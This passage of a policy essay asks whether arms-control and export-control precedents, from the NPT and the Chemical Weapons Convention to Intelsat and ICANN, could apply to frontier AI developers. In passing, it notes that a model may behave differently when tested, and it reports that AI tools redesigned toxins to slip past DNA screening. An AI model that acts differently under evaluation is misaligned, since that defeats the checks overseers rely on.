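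Iran was also at the centre of the failed review conference in May 2026. The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and this was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed text, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on a sentence faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States in 2015, over other issues.

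The treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not a conference agrees on a text. The more serious complaint is that the nuclear powers are not keeping their side of the bargain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them that if they did not disarm, they could not assume other countries would keep their promises. Kimball (2026) similarly argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that countries support the treaty in their speeches but do too little to carry it out.

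### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Three conditions made nuclear control much easier: governments controlled the technology first, its plants were hard to hide, and the essential material was scarce.

The government expertise that supported nuclear regulation is mostly missing for AI. When American companies got their own reactors in the 1950s, the government that licensed them had been building reactors for over a decade and employed many of the best experts. In AI, companies developed the capabilities first, so a government now has to obtain information that it once would have produced itself. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI Index.

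AI is harder to control than nuclear technology, but not impossible to control. Japan and West Germany built large private nuclear industries without the state monopoly that came first in the United States. Both countries accepted inspectors partly because they needed imported fuel. A country that needs imported chips might accept inspectors for the same reason, but the United States, where most frontier developers are, least needs other countries' permission to buy chips.

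Large AI training projects are hard to hide, at least for now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. But from the outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

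Enrichment plants also became easier to hide. Lilienthal's panel observed in 1946 that they were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the older method for the same output, and Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain. AI training could shrink in a similar way, or developers could learn to spread it over many smaller sites.

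### Are advanced chips like fissile material?

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is most promising on the third condition, scarcity. The best argument for it is that frontier training needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He uses this to argue for an IAEA for AI, among other things.

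Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, because each one is a separate object and could have its own serial number. They lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. A regime that controlled new sales could therefore gradually gain control of most of the useful stock, even if it missed many of the chips already sold.

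Counting would still have to be accurate. The OpenAI researchers estimate that the United States alone has more than five million AI chips. If 1 percent of them were missing from a register, that would be more than 50,000 chips, about twice as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. That many would no longer be enough to train a frontier model, but they might be enough to train one that could do serious harm.

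The best argument against comparing chips to fissile material is that the danger comes from the model rather than the chip. Fissile material is part of the bomb, so there can be no bomb while inspectors keep the material locked up. Chips are used to make a model, which can then be copied and run elsewhere on far fewer chips. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, though even centrifuges give inspectors more control, because a centrifuge plant has to run again to produce material for a second bomb, while a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. A published model also can't be taken back the way stolen plutonium can.

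Belfield's figures on suppliers fit this reading. He compares chips with dual-use goods, and among these, chips most resemble specialised machine tools. Controlling such tools is worthwhile, and suppliers have done it for half a century. But the nuclear regime can also control the material the tools produce, while a chip regime would have little control over a model once copies got out.

The amount that matters is also much less stable for AI than for nuclear material. The physics that makes 8 kg of plutonium a sensible threshold has not changed since 1970, though critics dispute the exact figure. The compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling as methods improve, which is one reason small open-source models caught up with GPT-3. Governments have used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute as a threshold for extra scrutiny. If the compute needed for a given capability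 halved every year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in five years, well below the threshold.

Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken his case. A government could lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut would extend the controls to more companies and universities, most of them harmless. Chip controls are therefore most useful for monitoring the few developers at the frontier, and they give governments time before many others can afford to reproduce the same capabilities.

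## How do chemical, biological and export-control rules reach private industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the best precedent for international inspection of private companies. Its inspectors visit factories that make ordinary commercial products, and the chemical industry helped bring about the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because drug companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Governments have also tried to control dangerous technology when it is sold or transferred, which has worked better for physical goods than for software.

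### How does the Chemical Weapons Convention work?

The CWC came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody had invented when governments wrote it. But inspectors need to know what to look for, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules:

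- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals that have some commercial uses but could easily help someone make a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both ink and mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics.

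The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most carbon compounds. It applies to a site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a compound that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Most of these products are harmless, but some of the plants could switch to making nerve agents, which typically contain phosphorus.

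Each country has a national authority that collects information from companies and passes it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Britain's deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals to supply this information and admit OPCW inspectors. Countries declare the past year's activities by the end of March, and declare in advance what they expect to make the next year. OPCW (2026) lists 66 countries that had something to declare and met the March 2026 deadline.

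Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 site or a plant that makes unlisted chemicals. At sites given five days' notice, they normally have 24 hours to check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They tour the plant, read its records and sometimes take samples.

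The treaty limits how many of these shorter inspections a country has to accept in a year. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, up to a maximum of 20. Britain declared 66 such sites in 2025, so its limit was six, and it received three. Because of the maximum, the biggest chemical industries get proportionally the lightest coverage. A country with 1,000 sites would receive at most 20 inspections, or one for every 50 sites.

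The OPCW can inspect roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide. It used to plan 241 of these inspections a year, but it planned only 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, or about 4 percent of the sites. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed an agreement to return to 241 in 2027. That now looks doubtful. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general said it would pause operational activities in December.

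### How do inspectors avoid taking trade secrets?

A chemical company's most valuable secret is often how it makes a product, and an inspector could learn a lot about that by walking through the plant. The treaty protects such secrets through "managed access", which it sets out most fully for short-notice inspections. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If it hides something, it must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that what it hid does not violate the treaty.

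Inspectors can also limit what they learn from samples. They usually analyse industrial samples at the plant and compare the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. They can set the software to report only matches, so the test can show that a tank contains no sarin without revealing what else is in it.

OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the other half of the arrangement, a strict policy on how staff handle the information that countries provide. The United States wanted more protection, so its 1998 law on the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. If other governments did the same, inspectors would find it much harder to resolve a serious suspicion.

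### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If one country suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection at any location in that country, public or private. The accused country has no right to refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

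On paper, the challenge inspection is among the strongest inspection powers in any arms-control treaty. But according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no country had requested one by July 2025. Governments have instead asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions in Britain, Germany, Malaysia and elsewhere.

A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence and may demand an inspection of its accuser in return. For years, the United States accused Iran of violating the treaty without requesting a challenge inspection. More recently, it has accused Sudan of using chemical weapons in 2024. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that the United States imposed more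 sanctions in July and called for further investigation.

Some lawyers think governments are wrong not to request challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that its rivals will never use it. But after almost 30 years without a request, a government that cheats has good reason to think the risk of inspection is small.

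Syria also shows that declarations can be incomplete. It joined the CWC in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors got much better access. OPCW (2026) reports that they had visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that Syria may have been obliged to declare at least two of them. In January 2026, Syria's national authority handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, which OPCW experts are still analysing.

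### Why did chemical companies accept inspectors?

The chemical industry's reputation suffered in the 1980s because Iraq had made chemical weapons with supplies from Western companies, and a West German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a weapons plant at Rabta. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), from Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP, treats the Rabta crisis as a sign that the spread of these weapons had become alarming.

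In September 1989 Australia invited governments and chemical companies to a conference in Canberra, which 65 governments attended (Hawke, 1989). Representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers promised to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections, mainly because of trade secrets. Bob Hawke, then Australia's prime minister, called the pledge the industry's first collective support for a treaty. It required little of the companies, but it gave negotiators an industry they could work with on the details.

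Before agreeing to the inspections, several governments also ran trials at commercial plants, which let companies see what inspectors would ask for and suggest ways to protect secrets. The Soviet Union reported a trial challenge inspection at a military facility to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty.

Trade gave companies a further reason to support the CWC. From 2000, countries in the treaty could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the CWC in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty days before it came into force. The industry's estimate was probably high, but the threat of lost exports was real and led a powerful lobby to support inspections.

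It also helped that the treaty banned almost nothing these companies wanted to sell. Few of them made nerve agents, and most could keep making their existing products if they filed declarations and accepted occasional inspections.

### Why does biology have no inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

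The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was in force. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation founded in 1973, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

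Soviet leaders could expect to get away with this because nobody had a right to inspect their laboratories. Some of them also seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating, and without inspections Washington had no good way to prove otherwise. But countries also have other reasons to keep such promises. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them.

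In the 1990s governments tried to add verification to the BWC through a protocol. The draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these and could have investigated suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

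American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. They had more to fear than chemical companies, since a few cells of the microbe that makes a drug could be enough for a competitor to grow its own supply. Russian officials had visited Pfizer plants in the United States in 1994 under a reciprocal arrangement, which reportedly made the industry warier. The companies also had less to gain, because they faced no serious loss of trade if the protocol failed. But their opposition probably wasn't decisive on its own, because US officials also objected strongly for other reasons.

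Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the BWC. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report. This figure overstates their progress because the talks operate by consensus, the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until the whole report is agreed, and the chair had put some of the hardest issues aside. Iran and Russia have raised objections, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

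The working group's last session is on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the group succeeds, the draft would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, as well as further talks on verification, but it would not create an inspectorate.

CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many people feared. That may be right, but most armies also found these weapons unreliable, and it is hard to separate that effect from the treaty's.

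### Can governments control the point of sale?

Export controls apply to companies without any international inspections. Iraq's use of Western chemicals led several countries to form the Australia Group in 1985. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each member requires its own companies to get a licence to export them. In 1994 the group described the purpose as preventing civilian industry and traders from becoming "unwitting contributors" to weapons programmes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, does something similar for conventional weapons and dual-use technology, including electronics and encryption. Neither is a treaty, both work by consensus, and China belongs to neither. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, which has struggled to update its lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have therefore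 agreed on many of their advanced chip controls outside Wassenaar.

Companies that make DNA to order began controlling sales before governments required them to. A laboratory can email a gene's sequence to one of these companies, which makes the DNA and posts it, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders. Their software compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and if there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. The US government published voluntary guidance on screening the following year.

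Screening DNA orders costs money, so companies that skip it can undercut those that don't. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. AI is also making screening harder. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. A fix caught most but not all of the redesigned toxins.

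Self-regulation by companies that sell synthetic DNA has made casual misuse harder and given governments a working method that they could make compulsory. It does much less to stop a customer who is willing to try other suppliers, and machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory could bypass the companies altogether.

US encryption controls show how a point of sale can disappear. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and the software that companies could readily sell abroad typically used 40-bit keys. Only about a trillion such keys exist, so a computer can try them all. In 1995 a French student broke the export version of Netscape's encryption in about eight days, using some 120 computers.

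By then, stronger encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, had released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. His supporters printed the code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers had counted more than 800 foreign encryption products. American companies were losing sales, and anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it. The government lifted most of the export controls in 2000.

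The controls probably delayed the general use of strong encryption, but they also left ordinary users less secure. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could make browsers use them.

Training a frontier AI model takes more than the published mathematics and home computer that a good programmer needed to write an encryption program, so a government has a chance to find the developer before the weights are published. After that, controlling the model is much more like controlling Zimmermann's program.

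### What would carry over to AI developers?

Inspectors could learn much about an AI company without copying its model weights or code. They could count chips, check electricity records and see whether the company had followed the safety procedures it declared. They could also run agreed tests on the company's own computers and take away only the results, much as OPCW inspectors can test a sample for sarin without learning what else it contains. Companies could try these methods in practice inspections before any treaty required them.

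Test results for AI models would be less reliable than those in chemistry. A laboratory can establish whether a sample contains sarin, but a model may fail a test because the test is badly designed or because the model behaves differently when tested. Control lists also go out of date. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the CWC's members did not add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 until 2019. The treaty's general ban already covered it, because the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose. That definition is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which can be used both to write software and to attack it.

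AI developers could gain some of what chemical companies gained. An international inspection might reassure their foreign customers, replace conflicting national checks and stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. Governments could strengthen the incentive by refusing to buy frontier AI from companies in countries that stay outside the agreement. That threat would matter even to American developers if enough of their large foreign markets joined.

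But a strict AI agreement would cost AI companies more than the chemical weapons ban cost chemical companies, which gave up weapons that hardly any of them sold. An AI company's most dangerous capabilities are often closely related to its most profitable ones, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws is also good at finding flaws to exploit. Developers would probably accept inspections of their security and testing much more readily than limits on their models' capabilities.

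An AI inspectorate would also need to keep good staff. OPCW inspectors generally serve for no more than seven years, and the OPCW says this makes it harder to maintain the necessary skills. Its members recently allowed it to rehire former inspectors. The problem would be worse in AI, where methods change faster and the companies under inspection could offer inspectors much higher salaries.

The OPCW is funded by its member states, and some of them pay late. If an AI inspectorate were funded the same way, its largest contributor would probably be the United States, where most of the companies it would inspect are based. The US government could then weaken inspections by paying late. A compulsory fee on frontier AI developers would be safer, provided that the companies had no say over how the inspectorate spent it.

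## When have private actors been given international duties or seats?

Private companies have sometimes voted in international organisations or signed binding agreements alongside governments. They usually accepted the duties involved because they needed something in return, such as a contract or an entry in a directory. Companies have signed voluntary texts more readily, but few came with a way to check compliance. Governments have also taken power back from private actors. Britain took 85 years to take it back from the East India Company, while seven powers agreed within weeks to end privateering.

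### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a trading company with an English royal charter. From 1765 it also collected taxes in Bengal, and it came to rule millions of people. Chesterman compares the company in the early nineteenth century with today's technology giants, which he thinks have less economic weight but arguably more cultural and political influence.

Parliament first gained real control over the East India Company through a bailout. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. It received £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act of 1773 required the company to show ministers its correspondence on Indian revenue and on civil and military affairs. The act also set up a governor-general and council in Bengal, and Parliament named the first members.

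An act of 1784 went further by creating a Board of Control, whose members could read the company's dispatches and change its orders on government, war and revenue. After that, Parliament mostly waited to demand changes until the company needed its charter renewed, about every 20 years. In 1813 Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the company's trading altogether. The company went on governing India and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large rebellion.

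Ministers therefore got information first, then the power to give instructions, and only much later control of the army. A government could copy the early steps by giving AI developers licences that expire and adding conditions at each renewal, without nationalising them. But the process took 85 years, which is far too slow for AI, and the last step required a war. The takeover also gave Indians no vote on how Britain ruled them. If Washington took control of a frontier developer, people in other countries might have no more say than before.

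### How governments ended privateering

A privateer was a privately owned ship with a government licence, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships. If a court ruled a capture lawful, the owners and crew could sell the ship and its cargo. Privateers gave governments a cheap navy. The United States had fewer than 20 seagoing warships when the War of 1812 began, and it licensed about 500 privateers during the war.

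The 1856 Declaration of Paris, which is unrelated to the 2026 declaration on AI, abolished privateering among the states that joined it. Seven powers signed it just after the Crimean War, and dozens of others followed. Britain gave up its claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships, and in exchange its own huge merchant fleet became safer. Britain and France were also giving up a practice they no longer used, since neither had licensed privateers in that war.

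The declaration put no duty on shipowners. Governments promised to stop licensing privateers, and a captain who attacked ships without a licence risked hanging as a pirate. The United States refused to join because it had a small navy and wanted all private property at sea to be safe from capture. It offered to join in 1861, when the Confederacy began licensing privateers, but the talks failed. The United States never signed, but it has not sent out privateers since.

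Hacking could bring back something like privateering. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant letters of marque, and a bill introduced in 2025 would have let the president issue them against online scammers. Governments could agree not to license private companies to attack foreign networks. Most companies would probably obey because they have a lot to lose, but criminals would continue to hack without a licence.

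### Why do employers vote in the International Labour Organization?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has set labour standards since 1919. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's conference. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* gives each delegate an individual vote, so an employers' delegate can vote against their own government's delegates.

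Governments nominate the employers' and workers' delegates to the International Labour Organization's conference, but they have to choose them in agreement with the main organisations on each side. The conference can reject an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote. If a government names a delegate for only one side, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government gains little by sending an employers' delegate without a workers' delegate.

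Adopting an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegation is complete, governments have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each. Governments therefore need support from at least one of the other groups. Employers don't have enough votes to defeat a convention alone, but they can help prevent a quorum by abstaining. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing narrowly missed its quorum after most employers abstained, and the conference did not adopt it until 2007. The ILO's governing body has the same proportions, with 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members.

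Voting on an ILO convention does not oblige employers to follow it, because conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. The United States has ratified 14 of more than 190, so an American employer can help write a rule that never applies to it. Employers' and workers' associations also have a part in enforcement, because they can complain to the ILO if a government breaks a convention it has ratified.

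Giving AI developers seats under this model would be harder. An employers' delegate represents thousands of firms, while a developers' delegate might represent three or four, most of them in the United States or China. There is also no obvious group to balance developers the way workers balance employers. During the Cold War, Western employers objected to sitting with Soviet "employers", who managed state factories and took orders from the government. A delegate from a Chinese AI company would probably face the same objection.

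### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, came closest to making a private company a party to an international agreement. Its main agreement, between states, was the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). It required each state either to sign a second, operating agreement itself or to choose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. The United States chose Comsat, a private company.

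Comsat and the other signatories of the operating agreement had to supply capital in proportion to their use of the satellites. In return they got repayment, compensation for the use of their money and a share in Intelsat. Comsat was an unusual company because Congress had created it in 1962 and, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

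Intelsat started in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States firm control. Votes depended on expected use, and Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent at first and never less than 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because new members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would have reduced 60.1 percent to 49.9 percent. Other histories give the starting share as 61 percent, which is consistent with the 50.5 percent minimum.

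The most important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the American votes, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and ended Comsat's management of the system by 1979.

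Intelsat worked well for some time, covering the whole world by 1969 and reaching more than 135 member countries by the mid-1990s. Use and investment were easy to measure, and the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations. The US government also had a monopoly on launching the satellites. Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, concedes that governments have played a much smaller part in AI than in satellites. Governments would be asking AI companies to share something they already have, whereas Comsat was created as part of the plan.

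Intelsat's member states privatised it in 2001, after cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business. They kept a small organisation, ITSO, to protect the public interest, including in the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the members regard as a common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) criticises the loss of several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, the national authority that had registered the position asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment strengthened the protection. These losses suggest that public duties are hard to enforce after satellites pass into private ownership.

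### Contracts for internet names

ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Groups of companies, engineers and users choose its board, directly or through a nominating committee, while governments give advice but have no vote. The US government oversaw ICANN's central technical work by contract until 2016. Since then, the board has needed a 60 percent majority to reject consensus advice from governments.

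Companies can beat governments at ICANN. Amazon applied in 2012 to run web addresses ending in ".amazon", and Brazil and Peru objected because the Amazon region shares the name. ICANN's board refused the application in 2014 on the governments' advice. An independent panel sided with the company in 2017, and ICANN approved the application in 2019.

ICANN binds companies by contract. A firm that wants to run a domain such as ".com", or to sell names in it as an accredited dealer, has to accept ICANN's terms and can lose its business if it breaks them. ICANN can enforce these terms because computers around the world consult the same central directory, whereas an AI model can run without being listed in one. Cloud providers could impose similar terms on developers who rent their chips, but Google, for one, has its own chips.

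### Do voluntary promises work?

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, while working for the US State Department. A year later, 17 governments backed the Montreux Document, which lists states' existing legal duties concerning private military and security companies and adds about 70 good practices. It creates no new obligations, and companies cannot join it. In a 2013 review, DCAF, a research centre in Geneva, found that supporting governments still had weaknesses in licensing and monitoring these companies and in holding them to account.

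Security companies got their own code of conduct in 2010. It covers matters such as the use of force and the vetting of guards, and more than 700 companies had signed it by 2013. That year, governments, companies and civil-society groups set up an association to certify and monitor members and handle complaints. Only about 135 companies joined at the start. Some of the others may have been too small to afford the fees, but many presumably did not want to be monitored.

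Customers have done much to make the code effective. The US State Department required companies to join the association to get work under its main contract for guards. The Russian mercenary group Wagner, which UN experts and others have accused of killing civilians in Africa, never signed the code and did not need customers that required membership. A government can also use its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

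France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. More than 1,000 governments, companies and other groups have backed its nine principles, which include preventing the spread of malicious software and stopping companies from hacking back at attackers, but Russia and China have not. Supporters do not have to report on what they do, and no inspector checks, so it is hard to say whether the Paris Call has changed anyone's behaviour. Some supporters have interpreted it loosely. Hungary backed it, but a senior politician in the governing party admitted in 2021 that the government had bought Pegasus, spyware that breaks into phones.

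In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed the original video only after the stream had ended, when the police alerted it, and then removed about 1.5 million copies in a day. Two months later, 17 countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to keep terrorist and violent extremist content from spreading online.

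In May 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, streamed his attack on Twitch, which belongs to Amazon, one of the eight companies. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on a smaller site got more than three million views before it came down. The large platforms had improved, perhaps partly because of the Christchurch Call, though new laws and worried advertisers were also pushing them to act. A 2021 consultation found more progress on responding to attacks than on explaining how algorithms recommend content, but it relied heavily on what supporters said about themselves.

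A known video is also unusually easy to block because companies can share a digital fingerprint that identifies copies of it. A dangerous AI capability has no such fingerprint.

### How many organisations let companies in?

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the law professor Kristina Daugirdas writes that 56 percent of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did so two decades later. Her source is *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito, 2016), which took the figures from the book *The opening up of international organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2013).

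The figures are less impressive than they sound. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) draws them from a sample of 50 organisations and 298 councils, committees and other bodies within them, with data ending in 2010. They count companies together with charities, scientists and campaign groups. They also record only formal rights, which may amount to no more than watching a meeting, not whether anyone used them.

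The share also depends on what one counts. In 2010, 208 of the sampled bodies were open to some private actors and 86 were completely closed, so about 71 percent were open by this measure, well below 90 percent. Bodies dealing with security and finance were the most closed, and bodies that make decisions were more closed than those that carry them out or monitor compliance.

Tallberg and colleagues find that international organisations tend to give private actors more access when those actors have expertise that governments need and when more of the members are democracies. Governments resist when they fear losing control over sensitive matters. AI companies have the expertise, but governments increasingly treat AI as a security issue. An international AI body would therefore probably let companies advise it long before it let them vote.

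Daugirdas argues that governments can also restrict private actors after giving them a role in international governance. More than 100 countries had adopted financial reporting standards from a private board by 2010, but after growing criticism, public authorities gained oversight of it through a new monitoring board. At the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor by 2012, and developing countries led a push for rules on dealings with private actors. She is right that governments decide who takes part in international bodies, but excluding an AI company from those bodies does not give governments control over what it builds.

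### The precedents compared

The table lists these cases alongside the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes and the controls on sales. The third column shows what an outsider could measure, whether or not anyone measured it well.

| Precedent | Who owned the capability | What outsiders could count | Who inspected | What bound private actors | Gap for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Governments first, then companies too | Plutonium and uranium | IAEA | National law and licences | Copied models leave little trace |
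| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly private industry | Listed chemicals and plant output | OPCW | National law, with international inspectors on site | Dangerous and profitable capabilities overlap |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments, companies and laboratories | Very little, since microbes multiply | No international body | National law | No agreed way to inspect, and models copy even more easily |
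| Encryption export controls | Companies and volunteer programmers | Commercial sales, but not downloads | National officials | Export licences | Nobody can recall published weights |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Orders | The suppliers themselves | Mostly voluntary pledges | Users can choose a less careful supplier |
| East India Company | The company | Revenue, trade and troops | British ministers | Charter and acts of Parliament | Developers have no charter to renew, and 85 years is too slow |
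| Privateering | Shipowners | Licences and captured ships | National courts | Loss of the licence | Criminals do not need a licence |
| ILO | Employers | Ratifications and working conditions | National labour inspectors, while the ILO reviews governments' reports | National law | Few developers, and no obvious group to balance them |
| Intelsat | Member states and their operators, jointly | Use and investment | Intelsat's own governing bodies | An operating agreement that companies could sign | Companies already own the models and chips |
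| ICANN | Companies that run or sell domain names | Registered names | ICANN staff | Contracts | A model needs no central directory |
| Montreux Document and security code | Security companies | Contracts and certified companies | Governments, and the association for its members | National law, membership rules and customers' contracts | The worst actors can stay out |
| 2018 Paris Call | Governments and companies | Supporters, but not compliance | Nobody | A public promise | No duty to report or accept checks |
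| Christchurch Call | Online platforms | Copies and views of known videos | Mostly the platforms themselves | A public promise | Capabilities have no fingerprint, and open models run in private |

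## What do existing AI agreements require of companies?

Most existing AI agreements require very little of companies that anyone could enforce. The EU's AI Act and a few American state laws give frontier developers legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. The international texts that companies have signed, including the Paris Declaration on AI of November 2026, are promises that nobody inspects and that carry no penalty. The useful questions about each arrangement are who signed it, what it requires a company to do, who checks, and what happens if the company doesn't comply.

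### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

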